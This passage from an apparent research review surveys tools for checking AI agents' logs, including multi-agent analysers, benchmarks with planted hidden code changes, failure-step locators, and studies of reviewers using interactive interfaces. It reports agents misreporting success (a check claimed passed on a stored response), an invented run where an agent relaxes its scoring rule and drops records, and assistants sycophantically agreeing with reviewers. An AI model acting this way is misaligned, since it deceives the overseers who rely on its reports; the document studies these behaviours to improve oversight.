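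In Transect's demonstration, the same model labelled every output five times, and all five labels agreed for 81.7% of the outputs. "Reflecting" and "interpreting evidence" were among the less stable labels, and outputs with those labels might also contain hypotheses that weren't labelled as hypotheses. Repeating the labelling shows how consistent the model is, but the model could make the same mistake five times. Pilditch and colleagues say that only human labels or some other outside standard could show whether the labels are right.

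### Scouts and investigators

With the tools so far, a person usually has to decide what to look for or notice it on a timeline. The Insights Generator, a system from the company Scale AI, starts from a broad question about why runs fail and proposes the specific behaviours itself. Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, divide the work among three kinds of model-driven agent:

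- The orchestrator takes the reviewer's question, sends out the other agents and writes the final report.
- Scouts read a sample of the logs and propose hypotheses. Their job is to suggest many different ideas, not to prove any of them.
- Investigators each take one hypothesis and test it on every log. They return it as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive.

An investigator might have a model record whether each run contains a certain kind of error, then calculate how often the error occurs in failed and successful runs. The investigator does this in a Python program that returns only the totals. The orchestrator can send out more scouts or investigators once it has the results. Only confirmed findings go into the report, each with its frequency and the identifiers of the supporting logs.

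This arrangement guards against seeing a pattern in five runs and assuming it holds for the rest, a common mistake in reading logs by hand. It doesn't help with rare behaviours that appear in none of the scouts' samples, because no investigator will test for them.

A confirmed finding also needs careful reading. In one example, agents used Python to answer expert-level exam questions, and in 94 of the 112 runs with a wrong answer (84%), the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model. That is unsurprising and explains little, because when a program runs normally and the answer is still wrong, the most likely reason is a mistake in what it calculates. The system also reported that cross-checking never caught the error in the 19 runs that tried it. If all 19 runs had wrong answers, as the wording suggests, this is unsurprising too, because a run in which the check worked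 would probably have ended with the right answer.

Manglik and colleagues gave the system and several others the same logs and question. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged the reports in pairs, with a tie counting as half a win. The table shows average win rates on two sets of logs, one from spreadsheet tasks and one from the exam questions.

| System | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full Insights Generator | 76.0% |
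| Insights Generator with generic subagents (no scouts or investigators) | 65.6% |
| Claude Code with subagents | 60.7% |
| Parallel analysts whose findings are merged | 51.3% |
| Insights Generator's orchestrator alone | 29.9% |
| Claude Code alone | 14.6% |
| Recursive language model | 10.7% |

Giving the orchestrator subagents raised the win rate by about 36 points, and dividing them into scouts and investigators added another 10 points. The recursive model came last, although that design did best in the previous section when a task required a judgment on every line. Win rates show which report the judge preferred, but not by how much. The judge also scored reports from 0 to 3 on a rubric, including some reports on a third set of logs. The full Insights Generator got 1.41, the recursive model 1.01 and Claude Code alone 0.67, although Claude Code had won slightly more often than the recursive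 model.

### Does the judge's favourite report help anyone?

Claude Opus 4.6 was both the judge and the model behind all of the systems in that comparison, so it might have favoured a familiar style. Manglik and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge the same reports again. The two judges' rankings agreed closely on the spreadsheet tasks and exam questions, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.95, and less closely on the third set, at 0.77. The ranking doesn't depend on one company's model, but it could still depend on something both models favour, such as detail or a confident tone.

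A better test is whether people can do more with the report. In one experiment, six professional software engineers received a report from the Insights Generator and six others received one from Claude Code with subagents. They weren't told which tool had written their report. They had 1.5 hours to improve the software around a spreadsheet agent, and Manglik and colleagues then tested the agent on 100 new tasks. In a second experiment, 16 engineers had two hours to improve an agent that does longer professional tasks.

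| Version of the agent | Spreadsheet tasks passed | Professional tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.0% | 19.4% |
| After engineers used the report from Claude Code with subagents | 43.2% | 18.4% |
| After engineers used the Insights Generator report | 57.4% | 20.5% |

On the spreadsheet tasks, the gains were 30.4 and 16.2 percentage points, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.016). On the professional tasks, the Insights Generator group gained about one point, or one and a half tasks out of 144, and the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Everyone in a group read the same report, so each experiment compared only two reports and can't show how much a system's reports vary.

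The experiment had no group of engineers without a report, so it's unclear how much of the 30.4 points came from reading one. A similar experiment with a coding agent instead of engineers suggests that it may be less than half. In that experiment, the original spreadsheet agent passed 41% to 44% of the tasks. A coding agent that saw neither logs nor a report raised this to 78%, compared with 84% for one given Insights Generator reports and 79% for one given reports from Claude Code with subagents. Engineers may gain more from a report than a coding agent does.

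Twelve experts who rated 23 findings one at a time saw little difference between the systems. On a scale of 1 to 5, the Insights Generator averaged 4.25 and Claude Code with subagents averaged 4.22, though Claude Code was slightly ahead on correctness. But the experts agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance (0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the near-tie is also weak evidence. The model judge compared whole reports, which may partly explain the larger gap in its results.

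The strongest reason for caution is that the reports the judge preferred did not appear to help the coding agent more. When the Insights Generator ran on GLM-5.3 Flash, a cheaper model with downloadable weights, the judge preferred its reports to the Opus 4.6 version in every round. With the GLM reports, the coding agent reached 82.8% on the spreadsheet tasks, compared with 80.0% and 87.9% in two trials with the Opus reports. On the professional tasks, its best result was 34 out of 144 with the GLM reports and 42 with the Opus reports. The Opus result was 33 to 34 when the researchers capped spending on analysis, which also affects the quality of the reports. Each of these results comes from only one or two trials.

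A model judge is also unreliable for measuring what a report has missed. To measure coverage, Manglik and colleagues' judge pooled the findings of all the systems and checked how many of the pooled findings each report contained. A behaviour that every system overlooked wasn't in the pool, so no report lost points for omitting it. Manglik and colleagues recognised that this measure wasn't independent and kept it out of their main results. A team with 1,000 logs could look for such gaps the way Blair and Maron did, by having people read some of the runs that no finding cites.

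## Wrong answers from the assistant and how to catch them

An assistant can give a wrong answer even when the right one is in the log. People use an assistant to avoid reading the log themselves, so checking its answers has to take much less reading than the log would. Reviewers can catch some kinds of error faster than others.

### Four kinds of wrong answer

| Error | Example from the invented run | What the reviewer finds at the cited step |
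|---|---|---|
| False account of a real passage | "The agent removed 40 duplicate questions (step 240)" | A command that deletes records with an empty field |
| Missed passage | "I found no sign that the agent excluded any data" | Nothing, because there is no citation |
| Correct quotation that doesn't support the claim | "The agent scored all 540 questions: '540 rows read' (step 240)" | The quoted words, followed by "500 rows written" |
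| Agreement with the reviewer's assumption | "Yes, it used exact match (step 38)", after the reviewer said they thought so | The first version of the script, which did require an exact match |

A false account is the easiest to catch because the cited passage contradicts it, though the reviewer still has to understand the command. A wrong answer that quotes the log correctly is harder to catch, because a quick look confirms that the words are there. In a demonstration by Sun and colleagues, a coding agent reported that its check of a live online service had passed and cited the test record, which was real and showed four passes out of four. But the software had reused a stored response and never contacted the service.

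The assistant's tendency to agree with the reviewer can cause any of the other kinds of wrong answer. In the table's example, the assistant quotes step 38 correctly, but the quotation doesn't support the claim because the agent replaced the exact-match rule at step 212. A reviewer who checked only step 38 would be wrongly reassured that the claim was true.

### Why "nothing found" is hard to check

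The reviewer can confirm "The agent changed the scoring rule at step 212" by reading one entry, but no single entry can confirm that the agent never changed it. The assistant could accurately cite step 150, where the old rule was still in force, but that wouldn't show that the rule stayed the same afterwards. Many positive answers also depend on a negative one. For example, "The final score comes from the rule introduced at step 212" is true only if the agent didn't change the rule again later.

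A negative answer is easier to check if the assistant describes its search, for instance by reporting that it opened every command that wrote to a file. Software can then count those commands and confirm that none is missing from the assistant's list. The reviewer can also ask a question that can be answered from a single log entry, such as how many questions went into the final score, because the assistant then has to cite a number whatever the answer is.

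Otherwise, the value of "nothing found" depends on the assistant's recall. Let p be the chance, before the search, that the log contains the event, and r the chance that the assistant finds it if it does. If the assistant never reports an event that didn't happen, then:

Chance that the event is there after "nothing found" = p(1 − r) ÷ [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 10%. With 90% recall, "nothing found" lowers the chance to about 1%. With 20% recall, it lowers the chance only to about 8%, so the reviewer has learned almost nothing.

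### Finding decisions that the user should know about

In October 2026, Sun and colleagues published AgentMonBench, which tests whether a model can find important decisions that nobody has pointed out to the user. It has three sets of 100 examples:

- **FeedbackTrace** uses real coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection. Each log stops just before the user objected to something the agent had decided. The model has to name that decision and cite one or two entries as evidence, without seeing the objection.
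- **SilentSwap** uses software projects with five hidden changes each. The written requirements stay the same, and the model has to find where the code no longer follows them.
- **SpecGAP** leaves the code alone but deletes requirements from the document, usually four or five. The model has to find what the code does that the document no longer specifies.

Only FeedbackTrace uses agent logs, and it covers only decisions that a user noticed, so it couldn't include a deletion that everyone missed, like the one at step 240. SilentSwap doesn't have this limit, because the researchers planted the changes themselves.

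To plant a change, one model chose a behaviour that the document describes, and another altered the code and wrote a special test for that behaviour. The project's existing tests had to pass before and after the change, so that they would not reveal it. The special test had to pass on the original code and fail on the altered code. Sun and colleagues then put all five changes into the project together. Each special test still had to pass when only the other four changes were present, which showed that it detected only its own change. Two human reviewers checked the explanations of the 500 changes and agreed on 93.6% of them.

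### Linking evidence to behaviour

Sun and colleagues also tested rearranging the material into what they call an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph before the model reads it. Ordinary software builds the graph without a language model. For a log, it joins each tool call to its result and splits the agent's messages into paragraphs. It then groups these pieces into behaviours, each linking a user request to what the agent did about it and what the agent told the user. Finally, it groups the behaviours by task. Every piece keeps a reference to its original place in the log.

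This should help because decisions that need the user's attention often involve a mismatch between the request, the action and the reply, which may be far apart in the log. In the invented run, the graph could bring together the request for exact match, the edit at step 212 and the final "Accuracy 84%". But that run has only one request, so grouping the steps by request would do little to narrow the search. It would narrow the search more in sessions with many requests.

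The table shows scores without and with the graph for three of the eight models. All the measures run from 0 to 1.

| What the score measures | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs: names the right decision | 0.513 → 0.508 | 0.378 → 0.480 | 0.420 → 0.505 |
| Logs: cited entries prove the decision | 0.588 → 0.565 | 0.450 → 0.573 | 0.518 → 0.598 |
| Logs: cites at least one of the reference entries | 0.540 → 0.580 | 0.480 → 0.600 | 0.550 → 0.610 |
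| Hidden changes: points to the right lines of code | 0.417 → 0.623 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.555 → 0.681 |
| Hidden changes: explains what changed | 0.583 → 0.603 | 0.223 → 0.268 | 0.690 → 0.730 |
| Deleted requirements: finds the gaps | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.494 → 0.558 |

Software calculates the scores for reference entries and lines of code. Two other models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max, judge the rest, and the table gives the average of their scores. The first two measures allow half marks for a partly correct answer. The score for explaining changes is stricter than it looks, because a project gets 1 only if the model explains all five changes correctly, 0.5 for four and 0 for three or fewer.

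The graph helps most with locating changed code and much less with explaining what changed. On logs, GPT-5.6 Terra gained nothing on two of the three measures. The gains in citing a reference entry shown in the table are small, at four to twelve sessions in a set of 100 logs, but all eight models improved. Most of the models ran with reasoning switched off and the others on a low setting, so all these scores probably understate what the models can do.

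A partial graph can be worse than no graph. When Sun and colleagues kept the tasks but stopped grouping entries into behaviours, Kimi K3's rate of citing a reference entry fell by 0.12, to below its rate on the plain log. The links between request, action and reply therefore seem to matter more than dividing the log by task.

The errors that remained on logs came from models not recognising what the relevant passage meant, rather than failing to find it. With the graph, three models that Sun and colleagues examined more closely failed on 55 to 59 of the 100 decisions by one judge's scoring, and in every case the evidence was in the text the model had received. On the two sets that used code, the evidence was in view in about 70% to 80% of failures. Better search would not have fixed the failures where the model already had the evidence.

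In the main test, the model is also told that every session contains a decision worth raising, which a real reviewer can't know. In a separate test, half of the sessions contained no such decision. GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alarm in 90% of the sessions that warranted one and in 88% of those that didn't, so its alarms were almost uninformative. The graph barely changed this, but it helped GLM-5.3 much more, increasing correct alarms from 46% to 54% and cutting false ones from 36% to 16%.

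### Naming the step that caused a failure

Reviewers often ask where a run went wrong. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines the critical step as the earliest one at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. This step is hard to find because failed runs contain many mistakes that don't matter. In a sample of 50 failed logs, annotators counted an average of 7.6 mistakes per log, and the agent later repaired about 62% of the non-critical ones.

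Their system, TrajDebug, works in three stages:

1. It goes through the log step by step, looking for conflicts. For each one it must quote two passages, the agent's mistaken commitment and whatever it contradicts, such as an instruction or an earlier result. If it can't quote both, it discards the finding.
2. It groups findings about the same contradiction, then checks whether the agent later corrected the mistake and whether it left a lasting effect.
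3. A model chooses the critical step, mainly from the mistakes that left a lasting effect or took more than half the run to correct.

For the edit at step 212, the two quotations would be the new scoring rule and the user's request for exact match. Comparing them is much easier for a reviewer than judging a general claim that the agent "misunderstood the task".

TrajDebug had the best average accuracy in the study, at 34.11% over seven sets of failed logs. The model it runs on, Qwen3-235B, averaged 25.69% when it read the logs directly, and the best model used this way, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 31.29%. TrajDebug found the exact step in 52.75% of customer-service logs but only 24.41% of programming logs, which averaged 120 steps. An answer one step away from the correct one counts as wrong.

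Removing the stage that looks for conflicts and quotes them lowered the average on those two sets from 38.58% to 33.59%. The stage also sorts mistakes into types, so the drop can't be attributed to the quotation rule alone. Cutting long logs short instead of summarising their distant parts lowered the average much more, to 17.56%.

A diagnosis can be useful even if it names the wrong step. Qi and colleagues gave agents advice based on their failed runs and let them try again. The average success rate rose from 78.1% to 88.9% with advice from TrajDebug, and to 87.3% with advice from a model that had simply read the log. Some of each gain probably came from having a second attempt, but no group tried again without advice, so the size of that effect is unknown.

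Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) report similar results in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They asked six large models to find the first mistake in long runs, and the best results were 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on computer-use tasks. Every model tended either to flag runs that had gone well or to miss real failures. A much smaller model that they trained on labelled runs did better than all six, so general-purpose models may struggle partly because they get little practice at this task.

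*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best model scored 11% on 148 logs annotated by people. That figure is now out of date, but newer models can still score poorly. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by the evaluation company Deepchecks in which GPT-5.4 scored only 0.146 on TRAIL's research tasks and 0.014 on its programming tasks when it read each log in one go. The scores rose to 0.616 and 0.638 when software had the same model check each step separately and then assess the run as a whole.

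Those scores are the share of flagged errors that match a human annotation in both place and type. They don't fall when the system misses an error, so they are little help in deciding how far to trust an answer of "nothing found". Low scores also need to be compared with guessing. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that an older model, GPT-4o, never named the exact step in TRAIL's logs, whereas always guessing the middle step would have been right for 10% of the research logs and 3% of the programming logs.

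### "Did it cheat?" and "It cheated, didn't it?"

Models sometimes favour what the user seems to believe, a tendency called sycophancy. In the AISI paper *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) measured how much this depends on phrasing. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on everyday and medical topics, then turned each into ten statements with the same content, such as "I believe that…" and "I am convinced that…". Three models answered all 440 prompts, and two models graded the answers for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

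Questions produced almost no sycophancy. Sycophancy was 24 percentage points higher for statements, and it rose as the user sounded more certain. Having a model turn the statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

The study didn't test log review. AISI's *Ask Don't Tell*, an April 2026 post about the paper, notes that the study's prompts were single messages on topics without a factually correct answer. A log gives the assistant evidence that should limit how far it shifts its answer toward the reviewer's opinion. But whether a changed scoring rule counts as cheating is partly a matter of judgment, and the reviewer's opinion can influence the answer most on such questions.

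Tag questions such as "It cheated, didn't it?" have a less predictable effect than plain questions or statements. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about personal decisions such as what to name a cat. Compared with "Is Luna the better choice?", the version ending in "right?" made 35 models agree significantly less often and eight significantly more often. The models that agreed less often were mostly newer. Claude Fable 5, for example, agreed 32 percentage points less often. In a smaller test, "isn't it?" had much the same effect as "right?".

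The user's opinion still influenced these models. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", 105 of the 106 agreed more often than they did with the neutral question, by an average of 24 points. They also agreed more with a hesitant "maybe?" than with "right?". A newer model might therefore wrongly answer "no" to a reviewer who asks "It cheated, didn't it?" and wrongly answer "yes" to one who first says that the agent cheated.

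Instructions can contain assumptions too. *SWAY* (2026) tested six models and found that imperatives triggered sycophancy more strongly and consistently than other forms. "Show me where it cheated" is an imperative that also assumes the agent cheated. "How did the agent decide whether an answer was right, and did that change?" assumes much less and leaves the reviewer to decide whether any change was cheating.

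### Checking the evidence for an answer

The easiest check is automatic quotation matching, in which software looks up the cited step and confirms that the quoted words are there. This catches invented quotations and wrong step numbers with almost no effort, and it can also show whether the words come from a tool result or from the agent's own messages. It would still accept "540 rows read", though, because it doesn't test whether a real quotation supports the assistant's answer. Showing the whole entry would help here, since the next words are "500 rows written".

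A second reader, either a person or another model, has to decide whether a passage supports a claim. A model is quicker but may be too lenient. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found this with Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model that judged the harder claims in their study. They checked 99 of its verdicts by making their own judgments before seeing the model's.

| | Model accepted the claim | Model rejected the claim |
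|---|---|---|
| Human found support in the log | 29 | 7 |
| Human found no support | 37 | 26 |

The human coded 63 claims as unsupported, but the model accepted 37 of them, more than half of the 66 claims it accepted in total. One claim that failed the hand check was "Created PR #117", meaning a request to merge code. The log contained commands that inspected a test run, but none that created the request. The model may have accepted such claims because the surrounding activity made them plausible. The sample covers only the harder claims, and a stronger model would probably do better, but the result shows why a second model's approval isn't enough without some comparison with human judgments.

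A second model checking an answer should see the claim and the full cited entries, but not the first assistant's explanation, which could bias its judgment. Using a model from another company may reduce shared mistakes, though the two models can still disagree. When two models judged AgentMonBench's log answers, their scores for whether an answer named the right decision differed noticeably, by almost 0.1 on average. The reviewer can use such disagreements to choose which entries to read personally. Agreement is weaker evidence, since two models can make the same mistake. Text in a log can also mislead any model that reads it.

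### Asking the opposite and planting known events

To check whether the assistant is simply agreeing with an assumption in the question, the reviewer can ask the opposite question in a new conversation. After "Did the agent change the scoring rule?", they might ask "Did the agent keep the same scoring rule throughout?" If the assistant says yes to both, at least one answer is wrong. The reviewer can also ask the assistant to reason through the opposite assumption within a single answer. *SWAY* found that this reduced sycophancy more than a general instruction to avoid it, which sometimes backfired.

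Consistent answers to reworded questions can all be wrong if the assistant missed a passage. For example, an assistant that never finds step 212, where the agent changed the rule, will say both that the agent didn't change the rule and that it kept the same rule throughout.

The best way to measure how often this happens is to plant events and count how many the assistant finds. A team could have an agent repeat the invented task with a hidden instruction to delete some records, then remove that instruction from the log before the assistant reads it. This is safer than adding a deletion to a finished log, where later row counts wouldn't match the added deletion and would make it too easy to find. As in SilentSwap, someone also has to confirm that each planted event had the intended effect.

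Suppose the team plants 20 deletions, one per log, and the assistant finds 14. Its estimated recall is 70%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. If 10% of real logs contain such a deletion, the formula for "nothing found" gives a chance of between about 1% and 6% that the log still contains one. That risk may be acceptable for a routine run but not for one with serious consequences.

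The estimate applies only to events like the planted ones. An assistant that finds 70% of the cases where an agent deleted records may find far fewer of the cases where it relaxed a scoring rule, so the team has to plant several kinds of event and vary how openly the agent describes them. The team can't plant kinds of event that nobody has thought of, and can check for those only by having a person read some of the logs in which the assistant found nothing.

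## Whether reviewers catch more errors with interactive tools

Even if an assistant finds most planted events, a reviewer who uses it may catch no more errors than without it, because the reviewer still decides what to ask, which entries to open and when to stop. Seven papers from 2026 tested people using interactive tools, six on agents' work and one on fact-checking. The experiments on agents' work had 8 to 14 participants each, so modest differences in their results could easily be due to chance.

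### Retrieval and noticing

If an experimenter gives people the invented run and asks, "At which step did the agent edit the scoring script?", the question tests retrieval, which is how quickly and accurately people find something that someone else has already decided matters. If the experimenter instead asks, "Would you accept this result?", people have to notice for themselves that the scoring rule changed and that 40 questions are missing.

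In the earlier formula for the chance of catching a decisive event, retrieval corresponds to f, the chance that a search succeeds. Noticing depends on c, the chance that something makes the reviewer suspicious, and q, the chance that the reviewer then asks the right question. A tool can greatly increase f without changing c or q.

Many experiments fall between these extremes. They show people an agent's answer and ask whether it is right. Participants have to find the error themselves, but being asked gives them a reason to suspect one, which they wouldn't have during a routine run.

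The most direct test would give two groups of reviewers a fixed summary and the same logs with known errors, and let only one group ask follow-up questions. No published study appears to have done this. Existing studies each test a different part of interactivity, such as a better display, drill-down or links to evidence.

### Looking up answers to set questions

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, tested retrieval almost in isolation. Eight people answered questions about two runs, using AgentGUI for one and the viewer that comes with the agent software for the other. The agent trained an image classifier in one run and refined a prompt for answering medical questions in the other. Each run had 14 or 15 questions, such as how the agent had spent its time, which files it had produced and what had gone wrong.

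Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI, 38% less than the 145 seconds they took with the other viewer. They answered 93% of the questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the other viewer. One score of 50% with the other viewer accounts for some of that gap. If that score came from a single participant, the other seven averaged about 84%.

Both viewers showed the same kinds of information and the quiz told people where to look for it, so the gains came from the layout, which separates reasoning from tool calls and shows on a timeline how long each activity took. The participants didn't have to decide what was worth asking. A comparable question about the invented run would be how many rows the command at step 240 wrote, and anyone trying to answer it would already be looking at the deletion.

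Retrieval improved much less in Hutter and Pradel's study of AgentStepper, a tool with one-sentence summaries and drill-down. Six people used the tool and six others read the raw logs in a code editor. They had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run in which an agent kept making the same edit until the run ended. The AgentStepper group scored 67% and the other group 64%. Scores varied widely within both groups, and people who knew more about agents generally did better whichever tool they used.

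The same people then looked for bugs, a task closer to noticing errors. For each of two failed runs, they knew that a fault in the agent's scaffold had caused the failure, and they had 12 minutes to find it. In each run, one of the six people using raw logs found the bug, compared with three of the five using AgentStepper. Hutter and Pradel excluded the sixth AgentStepper user, who already knew both agents. Across both runs, the success rate was 17% with raw logs (2 of 12 attempts) and 60% with AgentStepper (6 of 10).

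Hutter and Pradel call the difference statistically significant for both bugs, but the counts are too small to support that. If the tool made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in five for each bug.

AgentStepper also gave its users evidence that was very hard to get from the log. In one run, a tool reported success although the agent's code change had never reached the files. AgentStepper tracks the files themselves and displays each change, so its users could see that nothing had changed. People with the raw log had a success message and little evidence against it. As with the pizza order, a search assistant limited to the log could have repeated the error.

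### Deciding whether the agent's answer is right

More often, reviewers have to decide whether to accept a result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied this in three experiments with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which uses a web browser for the user.

In the first experiment, people ran the agent themselves and often got wrong results. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts gave a wrong figure. The most common cause was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened to six people, and only three noticed.

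The second experiment compared three ways of summarising a finished run. Each summary linked to annotated screenshots, and the full log was always available. The table gives counts calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Summary design | What it shows | Judged correctly when the agent was wrong | Judged correctly when the agent was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 |
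| Citation | A written justification with linked phrases | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 |
| Specification | The task's requirements, marked as met or not, and the agent's assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 |

Each design had its own three tasks, so the differences could come from the tasks as well as the summaries. People also spent longest on wrong answers with the specification, about nine minutes, compared with seven with the flowchart and five with the citation design.

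The participants' explanations support the ranking better than the counts do. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little except the process. A flowchart of the invented run might read "load questions, run model, score answers, save results", and a sound run would produce the same flowchart. A specification would list exact match as a requirement, which would give the reviewer a reason to check it.

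For the final experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the specification. It marks each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and links requirements and assumptions to the relevant places in the log. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

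The paper measures effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| | Ordinary log | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
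| Confidence when people missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The small rise in correct judgments did not come from catching more errors. Participants made 48 judgments with each interface, so the percentages correspond to 35 and 37 correct judgments. The average confidence scores show that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The ordinary log scored lower only because participants using it also rejected two correct answers.

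The new interface may have saved time, though the interval for that effect includes zero. More worryingly, people who missed an error were surer of themselves. The green ticks could be one reason. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick whenever the agent reported meeting it, even if it hadn't. Software that builds a checklist from an agent's self-report would make the same mistake. In the invented run, it might put a tick beside "Score all 540 questions".

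Participants could also use a browser to redo the task themselves, and many did. This may have reduced the difference in results between the two interfaces, and some of the 13 catches depended little on either interface.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a system that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and lets people use them, with the agent's searches and filters still in place. In one task, the agent had looked for a flat in Highland Park when the user wanted Detroit. A person who spots this in HANSEL can change the location on the page and see the right results. In the comparison condition, people had the answer with ordinary links to its sources. Both versions included a step-by-step log.

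Fourteen people each checked eight of an agent's answers, half of them wrong, and submitted what they believed to be the correct answer. They got 46 of 56 answers right with HANSEL and 42 of 56 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, they corrected 19 of 28 answers with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. On the tasks they got right, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it.

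The system can also leave out evidence. In a separate test on 96 runs, it found 86% of the pages that human annotators had marked as evidence. A reviewer who works only from the selected pages can't easily tell when one is missing.

In both studies, people worked faster with the interactive tool but still missed many wrong answers, even though the setting encouraged them to look for mistakes. They missed 11 of 24 with the new Magentic-UI interface and 9 of 28 with HANSEL.

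### Reviewing a failed run without set questions

Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DiLLS*, came closer to testing what people notice. Twelve developers each had 20 minutes per run to work out what had gone wrong in two failed runs by Magentic-One, a system in which one model directs several specialised agents. They used a chronological log for one run and DiLLS for the other. DiLLS lets people move from the overall plans to the actions in each plan and then to the log entries for each action.

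The developers reported an average of 3.67 failures per run with DiLLS and 2.25 with the plain log. The advantage was clearest for impractical plans and skipped steps. To spot a skipped step in a plain log, a person has to remember the plan while reading possibly hundreds of later messages. DiLLS shows the plan beside its results, which gave people a reason to suspect a problem. One experienced developer said they had never realised before that an agent could skip a task.

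However, Sheng and colleagues had no list of the true failures, so it is unclear how many of the reported ones were real. They asked participants to find supporting evidence and, as a partial check, measured how often the three people who reviewed the same run in the same condition agreed. All three agreed on 58% of the reported failures with DiLLS and 20% with the plain log.

This agreement is hard to interpret because a language model had already labelled the plans and actions in DiLLS as completed or failed. Three people who read the same labels may agree even when the labels are wrong. The developers were also more confident with DiLLS (4.50 out of 5, compared with 3.42), but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that confidence can rise without accuracy improving.

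### When people can ask questions

None of the results so far come from questioning a log. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first experiment, Magentic-UI included a chat box, but only two of the twelve participants used it to check the agent's work. The researchers removed it from both interfaces in the final experiment.

Participants disagreed about whether asking questions would help. In the second experiment, three people thought searching the log in natural language could be useful, but a fourth expected it to add more "ambiguity [and] mismatch". In the final experiment, three participants asked for a way to question the agent about its reasons. These are opinions about a feature they didn't have, and none of the three experiments measured whether chat helps people catch errors.

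Suh and colleagues' study of Atlas is the closest test of the limits of chat. Fourteen researchers each proposed two research goals, and an agent worked on each goal for an average of 84 minutes. The researchers then reviewed one of their two runs in Atlas and the other in a standard workspace, with about 20 minutes for each.

The standard workspace had a chat panel beside a document viewer. Participants could read the agent's account of the run and ask the agent for explanations, summaries or diagrams. Atlas had the same functions, plus a tree of the agent's decisions and six ways of arranging the papers, hypotheses and results it had produced.

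In an average run, the agent put off 22 options and ruled out 6. Both workspaces contained these options, since the agent's account mentioned them, but participants in the standard workspace often missed them. To find them there, participants had to pick them out of a long narrative or think to ask about them. One participant, returning to the standard workspace after using Atlas, said that to get the same information, "I need to be precise in my prompting."

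This fits the earlier argument about unasked questions, because participants didn't need to ask anything with the tree on screen. Eight of the 14 later treated the rejected and postponed options as a list of things they might try next.

Participants rated Atlas higher than the standard workspace for understanding the agent's decisions (median 6.0 versus 3.8) and for making sense of what the run had produced (6.0 versus 4.0). All of the comparisons between the two workspaces are based on ratings like these. Suh and colleagues didn't count how many rejected options participants found or test whether participants' conclusions were correct, and they say the study doesn't establish any gain in verification accuracy.

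Ratings are a poor substitute for testing whether reviewers catch more errors. In the Insights Generator study, for example, expert ratings showed little of the difference that appeared in engineers' results on spreadsheet tasks. The Atlas study also can't separate the tree's effect from that of the six other views. For some questions, such as whether two findings contradicted each other, several participants found both workspaces equally useful.

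Six of the participants went on using Atlas for about a week, and one error did come to light in that time. One of them had understood from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the dataset it was supposed to use. A follow-up question about the data might also have revealed this, but the summary gave no reason to ask one.

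During the same week, most of the six stayed in the chat panel and didn't discover the other views of the agent's output on their own, so those views couldn't prompt them. Suh and colleagues suggest that the chat should direct people to a suitable view when they ask a question. In the invented run, someone who asked about the 84% could then get the answer along with a list of every change to the scoring script and the results file.

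### A summary against a dialogue in fact-checking

Only one of these studies compares how accurate people are with a summary and with a dialogue, and it is about news claims. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) asked 961 people to judge whether claims were supported, refuted or impossible to settle on the evidence. One group received a summary with a suggested verdict and its sources. Another explored the evidence in a dialogue, choosing among the source, earlier fact-checks, arguments on both sides and answers to narrower questions. A third searched the web on their own, and a control group read unrelated news.

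Ten days later, the people who returned judged five new claims without Althea's help.

| Group | Accuracy straight after the task | Accuracy on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Exploratory dialogue | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

The dialogue was no more accurate than the summary at either point. This is limited evidence about fixed summaries of logs, because Althea writes its summary about the very claim the person has to judge, much as a search assistant answers a specific question. The writer of a fixed summary has no such question to work from. The result suggests that once someone has the right question and a well-sourced answer, further dialogue may add little. Churina and colleagues supplied the claims, so they didn't test whether dialogue helps people arrive at the right question.

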